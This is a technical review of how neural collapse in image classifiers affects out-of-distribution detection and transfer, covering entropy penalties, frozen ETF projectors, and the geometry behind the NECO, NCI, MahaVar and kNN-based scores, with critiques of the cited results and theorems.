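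They compared the layers of VGG17, a convolutional network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, on four of the OOD datasets. A layer's NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with its detection error and −0.60 with its transfer error. A low NC1 means strong collapse, so the more collapsed layers tended to detect better and transfer worse. The layers of a ResNet18 showed the same pattern.

The errors on these plots are not percentages. For each OOD dataset, Harun and colleagues rescaled the error E of every layer to

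(E − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest errors of any layer. The best layer therefore gets 0 and the worst gets 1. FPR95 values of 50%, 70% and 90% become 0, 0.5 and 1, but so do 98%, 98.5% and 99%. The correlation shows that detection and collapse rise together across layers, but not whether the improvement is large enough to matter. The four datasets also share the same layers and NC1 values, so the points are not independent.

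### An entropy penalty that spreads features out

In the networks that Harun and colleagues designed, the main body, or encoder, should resist collapse. They encourage this with a penalty on low differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is:

H(p) = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz.

For a single Gaussian feature with standard deviation σ, the entropy equals ½ log(2πeσ²). It is 0.73 when σ is 0.5, −0.88 when σ is 0.1 and −3.19 when σ is 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in σ lowers it by 2.3, so the entropy goes to minus infinity as the feature collapses to a point.

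The same happens to a mixture of C classes, because

H(p) ≤ π_1 H(p_1) + … + π_C H(p_C) + log C,

where p_c is the distribution of features in class c and π_c is the share of examples in that class. With 100 classes, log C is about 4.6, a fixed amount that cannot offset class entropies that fall without limit. Complete collapse would therefore make the penalty infinite. The converse does not hold. Features that lie in a thin sheet also have very low entropy, even if each class spreads widely within the sheet.

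The network cannot compute p directly, so the penalty uses the distance from each feature vector to its nearest neighbour in a batch of N images:

L_reg = −(1/N) × the sum over n of log(smallest value over i ≠ n of ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖).

Here z̄ is the encoder's feature vector scaled to unit length, which stops the network from lowering the penalty just by lengthening its features. An image whose nearest neighbour is 0.5 away contributes 0.69 to the penalty, and one whose nearest neighbour is 0.01 away contributes 4.61. A batch of 512 images holds about five from each class. Once the classes form clusters, an image's nearest neighbour usually belongs to the same class, and the penalty pushes their features apart.

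The training loss is the cross-entropy plus αL_reg, with α set to 0.05. In a smaller test on ten ImageNet classes, without the projector described below, raising α from 0 to 1 lowered the average transfer error from 77.8% to 65.0% but raised the classification error from 9.2% to 12.8%.

### A frozen projector that encourages collapse

Between the encoder and the final classifier, Harun and colleagues insert a projector of two layers, which turn 512 features into 2,048 and then back into 512. The projector's weights never change during training. Harun and colleagues set them to a simplex ETF, the arrangement that class means approach under neural collapse:

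√(D/(D − 1)) × (I − (1/D) 11ᵀ),

where D is the number of features, I the identity matrix and 11ᵀ a matrix of ones. Multiplying a vector by this matrix subtracts the average of its entries and rescales the result. With three features, (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1, −1) and then about (2.45, −1.22, −1.22). The matrix is square, and Harun and colleagues do not explain how they adapt it to layers with different input and output sizes.

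Such a matrix contains no information about the classes, so it cannot cluster a class's features by itself. The encoder, trained through the frozen layers, is meant to learn features that cluster after passing through them. Two other choices also favour collapse. The projector's output goes through L2 normalization, which Haas and colleagues had used to bring on collapse early. The loss uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class to about 0.9 instead of 1.

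Harun and colleagues also replace the encoder's batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch, with group normalization, which uses statistics from each image separately. They expect this to help transfer because OOD images have different statistics from the training images.

### Results for the encoder and the projector

The table compares the two parts with a plain network that has neither the penalty nor the projector. ViT-T is a small vision transformer. All errors are averages over the eight OOD datasets:

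| Network | Features | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Plain network | 0.766 | 94.92% | 49.54% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.62% | 41.85% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 65.10% | 66.36% |
| ResNet18 | Plain network | 1.110 | 97.40% | 49.42% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.17% | 47.72% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 69.70% | 63.08% |
| ViT-T | Plain network | 2.467 | 90.17% | 52.68% |
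| ViT-T | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.89% | 52.63% |
| ViT-T | Projector | 2.748 | 83.16% | 63.53% |

In every network, including the larger ResNet34 and ViT-Small, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, better at out-of-distribution detection and worse at transfer. An engineer can use the projector for detection and the encoder for transfer, with classification accuracy less than one percentage point below the plain network's.

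The datasets behind these averages differ widely. For VGG17, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 falls from 98.1% in the encoder to 48.2% in the projector, but on aircraft it only falls from 99.7% to 99.0%. A score with no information would accept 95% of OOD images at this threshold, so the projector's score is useless for detecting aircraft.

By the same standard, the plain VGG17 and ResNet18 are no better than chance, which is unusually poor. The plain ResNet-50 that Zhu and colleagues tested on ImageNet had an average FPR95 of 57.45% under the same score, although on different OOD datasets. Much of the improvement of almost 30 points over the plain networks is therefore due to a weak baseline.

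Collapse does not explain all the differences in the table either. The plain VGG17 is more collapsed than the encoder, with an NC1 of 0.766 against 2.175, but it is worse at detecting out-of-distribution data. The same is true of ResNet18. The full method improves ViT-T's FPR95 from 90.17% to 83.16% even though its NC1 rises from 2.467 to 2.748.

The comparison between encoder and projector also depends on where the encoder's logits came from, which neither the paper nor its appendix explains. The energy score needs logits, but the final classifier takes its input from the projector. Harun and colleagues probably trained a separate probe on the encoder's features, since they also report a classification error for the encoder. If so, the two energy scores come from classifiers trained differently, and part of the gap may not be due to the features. A feature-based score such as the Mahalanobis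 distance would avoid this problem.

### Changing one component at a time

Harun and colleagues also varied the components of the VGG17 network one by one. These comparisons are more informative about collapse, because nearly all of them measure detection at the same depth and with a classifier trained in the same way. NC1 and FPR95 here refer to the projector, and transfer error to the encoder:

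| Variant | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10% | 41.85% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% | 39.38% |
| No L2 normalization | 0.579 | 68.93% | – |
| Batch normalization | 0.372 | 69.47% | 51.96% |
| No entropy penalty | 0.260 | 67.46% | 44.56% |
| Entropy penalty doubled | 0.428 | 65.87% | 42.62% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 71.84% | 59.56% |
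| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37% | 45.37% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73% | 43.33% |
| Frozen ETF classifier | 0.088 | 69.49% | 57.42% |

Harun and colleagues emphasize the variants with a trainable projector and without L2 normalization, which both show weaker collapse and worse detection than the full method. However, five of the other variants are more collapsed than the full method and also detect worse. Across the ten variants, the rank correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is only 0.07, so NC1 barely predicts which variant detects best.

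The one-layer projector is the clearest exception. Its NC1 is slightly lower than that of the full method, but it accepts 87.37% of OOD images (FPR95), slightly more than the 86.55% accepted by its own encoder, which has an NC1 of 1.673. If the single layer uses the square matrix above, it only subtracts an average from the encoder's features, which L2 normalization then scales to equal length. Removing differences in length can lower NC1 without making novel inputs easier to recognize. The two-layer version also has a nonlinear step between its layers, which may matter more than the collapse.

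Freezing the final classifier as a simplex ETF produces by far the strongest collapse, with an NC1 of 0.088, but raises FPR95 by 4.4 points. The effect depends on the OOD dataset. FPR95 improves from 48.2% to 26.5% on CIFAR-100 but worsens from 42.4% to 73.0% on flowers, so testing only on CIFAR-100 would suggest that more collapse is better.

One or two datasets also account for much of the benefit of the other components. L2 normalization lowers the average FPR95 by 3.8 points, nearly all of it from flowers and pets. Group normalization lowers it by 4.4 points, and three quarters of that comes from CIFAR-100. Harun and colleagues report one figure per variant, with no spread across random seeds. Given the variation between runs that Zhu and colleagues found, differences of about four points are weak evidence that any one component helps.

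The frozen projector makes a larger difference, 8.9 points. It also lowers the classification error from 15.1% to 12.6%, so the network may detect out-of-distribution inputs better because it classifies better.

### How the optimizer may affect the energy score

The near-chance results may result from how the energy score interacts with AdamW, the optimizer that Harun and colleagues used. AdamW scales each weight's update based on its recent gradients and applies weight decay separately. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 3,900 networks and found that this separate weight decay prevents full neural collapse. In one comparison on images of clothing, NC1 ended at 0.20 with AdamW and at 0.05 with SGD, the optimizer that Papyan and colleagues used.

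They explain this by the sum of the classifier's weight vectors, w_1 + … + w_C, which must shrink to zero under full collapse. The cross-entropy gradient never changes this sum, so with SGD, weight decay shrinks it exponentially. With AdamW, the rescaled updates can change the sum, and it grew during training in the clothing experiment.

Zhao and colleagues did not test detection, but the sum matters for the energy score. The average of an input's logits is

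(w_1 + … + w_C)·h / C + a constant.

If the sum is zero, the average is the same for every input. Otherwise it varies with the features h. Softmax ignores a shift that all logits share, so training does little to limit this variation, but the energy score includes it in full. The variation could therefore hide the differences between familiar and novel inputs.

One metric that Harun and colleagues report, ‖b + Wμ_G‖, fits this idea. It is the length of the logit vector that the network gives to the average feature vector, where W contains the classifier's weights and b its constants. For VGG17, it is 37.5 in the plain network, 5.4 in the encoder and 0.3 in the projector. For ResNet18, the values are 31.4, 10.7 and 0.5. In both cases the values rank in the same order as FPR95, but ViT-T does not follow the pattern. Over the ten variants above, the metric has a rank correlation of 0.54 with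 FPR95, compared with 0.07 for NC1. Ten networks are too few to establish a link, and a long logit vector can also come from differences between classes instead of a shared shift.

Harun and colleagues report only the energy score, so their results cannot separate the effect of collapse on the features from its effect on this score. A simple test would be to repeat the comparison with the maximum softmax probability, which does not change when all logits shift by the same amount.

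The choice of optimizer also limits the range of collapse in the study. Most of the projectors have an NC1 between about 0.25 and 0.6 and may be far from full collapse. The results therefore provide little evidence about the late stage at which Haas and colleagues found that further collapse does harm.

### Later tests of the trade-off

Layers differ in depth as well as collapse. A later layer has processed the image further and usually separates the training classes better, which could help detection by itself. To isolate the effect of collapse, an experiment has to change it while keeping the layer the same. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the study, but two later experiments change collapse within the same layer in other ways, with opposite results.

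Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, varied the temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax during training. A high temperature makes the initial predictions almost uniform, so the network has to increase its logits greatly to lower the loss. It does so mainly along a few directions, and the features then concentrate in those directions.

For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, this reduced the number of independent directions in the logits, or rank, from 99 to 72. Masarczyk and colleagues measured detection with NECO, the score that Ben Ammar and colleagues built on neural collapse. These are their results for near OOD data:

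| Training data | OOD data | Network | AUROC, normal | AUROC, high temperature | FPR95, normal | FPR95, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.637 | 0.770 | 90.4% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 0.624 | 0.764 | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.778 | 0.875 | 73.3% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 0.740 | 0.862 | 73.6% | 57.2% |

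A pretrained vision transformer improved much less, from 0.981 to 0.983 when trained on CIFAR-10.

Transfer got worse, as Harun and colleagues would predict. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on each layer and measured how far accuracy on a new dataset fell from the best layer to the last. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the drop grew from 16% to 51%. In a separate comparison of many networks, those that transferred better tended to be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

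This supports the trade-off with a second score and without a difference in depth. But the collapse differs from neural collapse, which has a rank of 99 when complete with 100 classes, compared with the rank of 72 here. Masarczyk and colleagues note that their networks only partly meet the conditions of neural collapse. Rank also does not explain all the gains, since ResNet-18 improved on CIFAR-10 with a rank of 9 at both temperatures. Temperature also changes how the logits grow, which may affect detection separately.

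Ray (2026) reports the contrary result in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, after training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss. This extra loss tightens clusters by pulling each feature vector toward the centre of its class. It improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC across SVHN, part of CIFAR-100 and random noise from 0.9483 to 0.9366. Ray argues that tight clusters distort the covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

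The drop of 0.012 is small. Ray also combines that distance with two other measurements in a small network trained partly on 5,000 SVHN images, so the result does not test the distance alone. Still, both versions use the same layers and detector, and the more compact features did worse.

Less collapsed layers can also contribute to detection. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) compares an input's features with the mean of each class at several layers, takes the highest cosine similarity at each layer and averages the results. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an average AUROC of 0.950 over five OOD datasets, against 0.890 for the energy score. The two methods differ in the score as well as the layers used, so the result does not show that any single early layer beats the last one. It does suggest that the encoders' poor results in Harun and colleagues'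 study may depend on the energy score.

It is also not settled whether weakening collapse improves transfer. Zhao and colleagues cite 2021 work by Galanti and colleagues that found that neural collapse improves it. When Harun and colleagues tested the VGG17 encoder, the entropy penalty weakened collapse and reduced transfer error by only 2.7 points, whereas switching from batch to group normalization reduced it by 10.1. Group normalization also weakened collapse, but it removes the dependence on batch statistics too, which alone could help with images from a new dataset.

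## Geometric arguments for why collapse helps some scores and harms others

Experiments that change collapse within a single layer have given opposite results. One likely reason is that longer training has two effects. It tightens the clusters of in-distribution (ID) features, which makes a novel input outside them stand out more. But it also moves the features of novel inputs, sometimes toward the clusters. The outcome depends on the size of each effect and on which directions in feature space the score uses.

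### Tighter clusters and moving features

Suppose a network has three classes and three features. The class means have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane:

μ_1 = (1, 0, 0), μ_2 = (−0.5, 0.87, 0), μ_3 = (−0.5, −0.87, 0).

This is the simplex ETF for three classes, and the overall mean is zero. The third axis is perpendicular to the plane. Within each class, the features scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. A novel input has the features (0.3, 0, 0.8), so its distance from the nearest class mean, μ_1, is

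√(0.7² + 0² + 0.8²) = 1.06,

or 3.5 standard deviations.

If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and the novel input's features don't move, the same distance becomes 21 standard deviations. If the features instead move to (0.8, 0, 0.1), the distance falls to 0.22, or 4.5 standard deviations. The input is then slightly easier to detect than at the start, because the standard deviation shrank by a factor of 6 and the distance by a factor of 4.8.

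This comparison assumes that new ID inputs cluster as tightly as the training examples. If so, 95% of them lie within 2.8 standard deviations of their class mean, and a detector with this threshold rejects the novel input at every stage. If they instead scatter with a standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold has to rise to 8.4 training standard deviations to still include 95% of them, and the detector accepts the novel input after its move.

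The move also turns the feature vector toward the plane of the class means. The share of its length that lies in that plane rises from 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.8²) = 0.35 to 0.8/√(0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.99.

### How five scores respond

To compute logits, suppose that each weight vector is four times its class mean, as self-duality allows, and that the constants b_c are zero. The table gives the scores once the standard deviation is 0.05. The last column adds a second novel input, with features halfway between μ_1 and μ_2:

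| Score | ID input at μ_1 | Novel input before the move | Novel input after the move | Halfway between two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 21.3 | 4.5 | 17.3 |
| Energy | 4.00 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 1.72 |
| NECO | 1 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 1 |
| NCI, without its length term | 4 | 1.40 | 3.97 | 2 |
| Length outside the plane | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

For the Mahalanobis distance and the length outside the plane, high values indicate a novel input. For the other scores, low values do.

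The energy score ignores the third coordinate because no weight vector has a component along that axis. Changing that coordinate from 0.8 to 8 would leave the novel input's energy at 1.49. Tighter clusters don't change this energy either, but they raise the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs from about 2.2 to 3.7. The move then raises the novel input's energy to 3.22, which removes most of the gap between it and the threshold.

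The Mahalanobis distance uses all three directions, but strong collapse can make it unstable. Suppose the training features hardly vary along the third axis, with a standard deviation of 0.001 there and 0.05 in the plane. The squared distance of the novel input before its move is then

(0.7/0.05)² + (0.8/0.001)² = 196 + 640,000.

After the move it is 16 + 10,000, so the third axis still dominates. This makes small deviations along that axis visible, including harmless ones. If new ID inputs vary by 0.01 along it, the axis contributes 100 on average instead of 1.

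When the covariance matrix is nearly singular like this, software often adds a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. With a constant of 0.01, the two squared distances become about 103 and 4.2. A pseudoinverse that treats the variance along the third axis as zero gives 196 and 16. So the same collapsed network can produce very different Mahalanobis scores depending on how the software inverts the matrix.

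NECO, from Ben Ammar and colleagues, is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the training data:

NECO(x) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

P projects h onto the first d principal components of the training features, the directions in which those features vary most. Under full collapse, these directions span the class means. NECO easily detects the novel input before the move. But it gives a perfect score to the input halfway between two classes, because the score doesn't depend on where in the plane a feature lies.

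NCI, from Liu and Qin, also takes the predicted class c into account:

NCI(x) = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖_1.

The first term measures alignment with the weight vector of that class and drops to half its maximum for the input between two classes. The second term is the sum of the absolute feature values, weighted by α, and lowers the score of inputs with short feature vectors. This term does not help in this example because the novel input has a sum of 1.1 before its move, while an input at μ_1 has a sum of 1.

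Residual scores measure only the length outside the main directions, ‖h − Ph‖, which falls from 0.8 to 0.1 with the move. In standard deviations of the ID features along the third axis, this length rises from 2.7 to 16 as the clusters tighten, then falls to 2 after the move. The residual score therefore ends up worse than at the start, while the Mahalanobis distance ends up slightly better.

Residual length also depends on the overall length of the feature vector. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that a residual score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.725 on SVHN but only 0.460 on CIFAR-10, which is worse than chance. NECO, which divides by the overall length, reached 0.886 on SVHN and 0.703 on CIFAR-10. The residual score would do worse than chance on CIFAR-10 if those images have shorter feature vectors, and so shorter residuals, than CIFAR-100 images.

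### Why novel inputs can land on known classes

In feature collapse, the problem DDU is designed to prevent, the move in the example goes so far that the novel input ends up with the same features as a familiar one. Cross-entropy rewards only differences that help separate the training classes, and weight decay penalizes weights that serve any other purpose.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for a linear model with two classes. Each input is x = ya + s, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the class. With weight decay, the best features depend only on the input's component along a. If a is the first of two coordinates, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) get identical features, even if the second coordinate never exceeded 2 in training. The theorem applies to the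 linear model and only makes feature collapse plausible in deep networks.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports feature collapse in a small network trained to separate two clouds of points. The network mapped the input plane almost onto a line and placed a point far from both clouds on top of the training data in feature space. A network with residual connections and spectral normalization kept that point separate from the training data.

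They also proved that a training objective used in deep kernel learning encourages feature collapse. Deep kernel learning feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its training data. Part of the objective decreases as the features line up. The proof does not cover ordinary cross-entropy training.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, one such model had an AUROC of 0.498 with an unconstrained VGG-19 and 0.959 with a spectrally normalized Wide-ResNet. A second model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. These comparisons change both the architecture and the constraint, so they do not isolate the benefit of preserving distances. An illustration by Mukhoti and colleagues has the same limitation, since it shows the densities of handwritten digits and clothing images overlapping in LeNet and VGG-16 but not in a spectrally normalized ResNet-18.

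*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to residual connections. It also finds that preserving more information can hurt performance. Forcing a network trained on plain digits to encode colour made it do worse on coloured digits.

The constraint also needs a measure of distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that such a measure is hard to choose for images. Shifting a photograph of a truck by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values without making it less familiar.

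*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that limiting how far a network can stretch distances may itself worsen feature collapse. It cites a theorem that, for Gaussian inputs, a tighter limit concentrates the outputs around their mean. But the theorem concerns only absolute spread, so it does not show that detection gets worse. Dividing every feature by ten also concentrates the features, but leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

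### What the theorems behind NECO and NCI cover

The alignment that NCI measures has been proven only for training examples under full collapse. Liu and Qin's measurements on trained networks support the hypothesis that new ID inputs align with the weights more closely than OOD inputs do.

The length term in NCI has less theoretical support. Liu and Qin argue that ID features have to lie far from the origin to form a simplex ETF. But an ETF fixes only the angles and relative lengths of the class means, so it remains an ETF if every feature shrinks by a factor of ten. Collapse therefore motivates the length term but doesn't imply that OOD features are shorter than ID features.

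The theorem for NECO covers OOD inputs, but it assumes most of what it is meant to explain. If the first two properties of neural collapse hold and the mean of all OOD features is orthogonal to every class mean, the NECO score of that OOD mean is zero, while ID inputs have nonzero scores. Individual OOD inputs can still score highly if their features cancel out in the mean, as (0.8, 0, 0.1) and (−0.8, 0, 0.1) do in the three-class example.

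The proof also relies on the false lemma that projecting onto principal components preserves right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but projecting both onto the first axis gives the same vector. The theorem does not need this lemma, because if the principal components all lie in the span of the class means, a vector orthogonal to every class mean is also orthogonal to every principal component.

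Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply NECO by the largest logit for some networks, which restores information about where a feature lies among the classes. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this multiplication raised the average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.789. In their main results, they also chose the number of principal components separately for each OOD dataset, which isn't possible when the novel inputs are unknown.

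Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, combine a similar measure with softmax entropy. They compute the angle between a feature vector and the main subspace of the training data:

θ(x) = arccos(‖Ph̄‖ / ‖h̄‖),

where h̄ is the feature vector measured from a different origin. With the same origin and subspace, this would rank inputs exactly as NECO does, because the arccosine only reverses the order. Across three ImageNet networks and four OOD datasets, the angle alone had an average AUROC of 0.909 and entropy alone 0.825, while the combination reached 0.927. Neural collapse motivates this design, but Zhang and colleagues do not prove that OOD inputs have larger angles.

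### The variance of distances across classes

MahaVar, from Kim and Yoon, uses the distances to all the class means. They observed that an ID input usually lies close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances vary a lot. An OOD input tends to have more similar distances to all of them. MahaVar adds this variance to the usual Mahalanobis score:

S(x) = −(smallest value over c of d_c) + α × (variance of d_c over the classes),

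where d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from class c after the feature vector has been scaled to unit length. The smallest-distance part alone is the Mahalanobis++ score of Müller and Hein.

Kim and Yoon's first theorem uses ordinary squared distances. If the class means form an ETF and every ID feature lies within a fixed radius of its class mean, the variance for ID inputs stays between two bounds. As the radius shrinks to zero, both bounds approach

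(C − 1)K⁴/C²,

where K is the distance between two class means. In the example, K² is 3, so the limit is 2. A direct calculation agrees, because an input at μ_1 has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3, whose variance is 2.

When scaled to unit length, the novel input has a variance of 0.25 before the move and 1.97 after it. In this ideal geometry, the variance equals 4/(C − 1) times the square of the NECO score. The two scores therefore rank inputs identically, and neither can detect an OOD input that has moved entirely into the class subspace. This equivalence does not hold in real networks, and MahaVar itself uses Mahalanobis distances.

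The second theorem guarantees that every ID input has a higher variance than a given OOD input if the OOD features are nearly perpendicular to all the class means. Under complete collapse with C classes, the cosine between the OOD features and each class mean must be below 1/√(C − 1) in absolute value. This limit is 0.33 for ten classes but only 0.032 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Even a random direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space of a ResNet-50 would typically exceed the limit for about 150 class means, so the guarantee rarely applies at that scale.

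A further result does not require this condition but assumes that all ID features lie exactly in the class subspace, which Kim and Yoon describe as an idealization. They observed only that ID features had a larger average share in the subspace than OOD features, in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

Adding the variance improved the average results on all three benchmarks:

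| Training data | AUROC, Mahalanobis++ | AUROC, MahaVar | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ | FPR95, MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.911 | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.828 | 0.838 | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.878 | 0.886 | 47.4% | 44.7% |

The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks. The AUROC gain was 0.003 for the vision transformer and 0.012 for each of the other two. The vision transformer may have gained less because an ETF needs at least C − 1 dimensions, and it has only 768 features for 1,000 classes. But the evidence for this is weak, because there are only three networks and they differ in many other ways.

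The variance alone has an AUROC of only 0.599 on ImageNet, so most of the information comes from the nearest distance. MahaVar also needs a suitable α, which Kim and Yoon tuned on OOD validation data. For ResNet-50, the validation AUROC fell from 0.928 at the best α of 0.05 to 0.893 at 0.2.

### Whether a few strong directions hide simple inputs

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that collapse can make a detector miss even simple images such as handwritten digits. Their argument concerns the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, the distance from an input's features to those of the k-th closest training example.

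Suppose an ID input usually lies 0.3 from that neighbour within the main subspace and 0.01 outside it. A novel input that lies 0.3 away within the subspace and 0.1 outside it deviates ten times as much as usual outside the subspace. But its total distance is √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316, only about 5% more than the ID input's 0.300, because the distance within the subspace makes up most of the total.

Peng and colleagues measured how unevenly variance is spread across directions by dividing the variance inside the main subspace by the variance outside it. For a Wide-ResNet, this ratio was 28 on CIFAR-10 and 490 on CIFAR-100. The two values may not be comparable, because 490 must refer to a larger subspace than the one the CIFAR-100 detector uses. That detector keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the variance, which would give a ratio of about 19.

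A high ratio also does not imply that anomalies are hidden. Most of the variance inside the subspace is between classes, but the nearest neighbours of an ID input usually belong to its own class. As the classes tighten, the distance of 0.3 in the example shrinks toward zero, and a fixed deviation of 0.1 becomes easy to detect. Anomalies are hidden only if features within a class vary more inside the subspace than outside it.

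Peng and colleagues' remedy, D-KNN, computes kNN distances separately for the two parts, standardizes each with its ID mean and standard deviation, and averages them. They give a theorem that bounds its error by 4σ²/Δ², where σ is the ID standard deviation and Δ is a fixed gap between the average ID and OOD scores, so the error vanishes as σ approaches zero. Assuming a fixed gap rules out the possibility that OOD features move toward the clusters. The proof also bounds only the error of rejecting ID inputs, not that of accepting OOD inputs.

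These are their FPR95 values for the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ViM combines the residual length with the logits:

| Score | MNIST | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| ViM | 97.0% | 69.8% | 79.1% |
| kNN | 31.3% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 32.0% | 35.6% |

D-KNN improves on kNN for all three datasets, but the MNIST column does not fit well with the argument that large variance in other directions hides the anomaly. If that were the only problem, the Mahalanobis score should detect the digits, because it scales each direction by its spread. Instead, it classifies every digit as in-distribution, while the energy score flags nearly all of them as out-of-distribution. The digits may have short feature vectors, which would make both their logits and their residuals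 small. D-KNN scales the features to unit length, so a short residual would not make a digit look in-distribution.

The benefit also varies between networks. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, plain kNN already had an FPR95 of 1.6% on MNIST, and D-KNN raised it to 5.5%. With a ResNet-18, D-KNN lowered the FPR95 on MNIST from 83.5% to 54.9% but did worse than kNN on SVHN.

Moving OOD features out of the class subspace can also harm kNN, as *GEODE* (2026) shows for a training method called PFS. With PFS, only 7.3% of the squared length of OOD features remained in the directions the classifier uses, yet kNN had an AUROC of 0.144, far worse than chance.

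High dimensions help explain how this can happen. Suppose there are 512 features and the class means have length 1. If each feature has a within-class standard deviation of 0.05, two examples of the same class typically lie √(2 × 512) × 0.05 = 1.6 apart. An OOD input at the origin is only about √(1 + 512 × 0.05²) = 1.5 from a training example, so it looks more familiar than an ID input. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the distances are 0.96 and 1.21, so the tighter clusters make the OOD input detectable.

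### Rank loss in models trained on a single domain

Yang and colleagues argue that collapse is especially harmful when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Features that distinguish slides from other images do not help tell one tissue from another, so training may discard them. The network could then fail to distinguish a photograph of a street from a slide.

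They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight such datasets and measured the effective rank of the features:

r = exp(−(λ_1 log λ_1 + … + λ_d log λ_d)),

where λ_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal component. If five directions each hold a fifth of the variance, r is 5. The networks have 2,048 features, but on six datasets the effective rank was close to the number of classes:

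| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Share of variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% |
| Fashion | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% |

The yoga network's features span few directions but still vary widely within each class, so low rank does not imply tight clusters. Low rank also occurs outside single-domain data, since full neural collapse on CIFAR-10 leaves only nine directions.

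Yang and colleagues use a theorem to explain why distance scores should fail in such networks. They assume that ID and OOD features differ by at most ε inside the class subspace and have an average squared length of at most τ² outside it. The distributions of ID and OOD kNN distances then differ by at most ε + 4τ².

As stated, this bound is too small. If every ID feature is at (1, 0, 0) and every OOD feature is at (1, 0, 0.1), the kNN distances are 0 and 0.1, but the bound is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The first step of the proof gives a term proportional to τ, not τ².

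Even a corrected bound would not imply poor detection. In this counterexample, the difference is small in absolute terms, but the AUROC is 1. Dividing all features by 1,000 would make the difference tiny without changing the AUROC. A useful theorem would have to compare the OOD deviation with the spread of ID scores.

A companion result for the softmax and energy scores has the same limitation, but it does confirm that these scores lose information outside the directions the classifier uses, as in the three-class example. For the Mahalanobis score, Yang and colleagues point out that adding a constant λ to the variances limits how much the score can amplify a small residual. This limit matters if OOD features also have little length outside the class subspace.

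Their measurements suggest that some of the signal survives. On the six low-rank datasets, OOD features had a larger average component outside the subspace than ID features in 28 of 30 data splits. Scores that use this component did best on images from other domains, with an average FPR95 of 25.6% for Mahalanobis and 26.4% for ViM, compared with 52.7% for energy. (Yang and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.)

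Rank also does not predict which datasets are difficult. The Mahalanobis FPR95 was 6.3% for fashion and 12.7% for colon tissue, both of which had severe rank loss. With DINOv2, the highest Mahalanobis FPR95 was 59.8%, for rocks, the dataset where the ResNet-50 had kept the highest rank. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained on varied images and then fine-tuned on each dataset. The rock dataset has only about 1,200 training images, which may matter more than rank.

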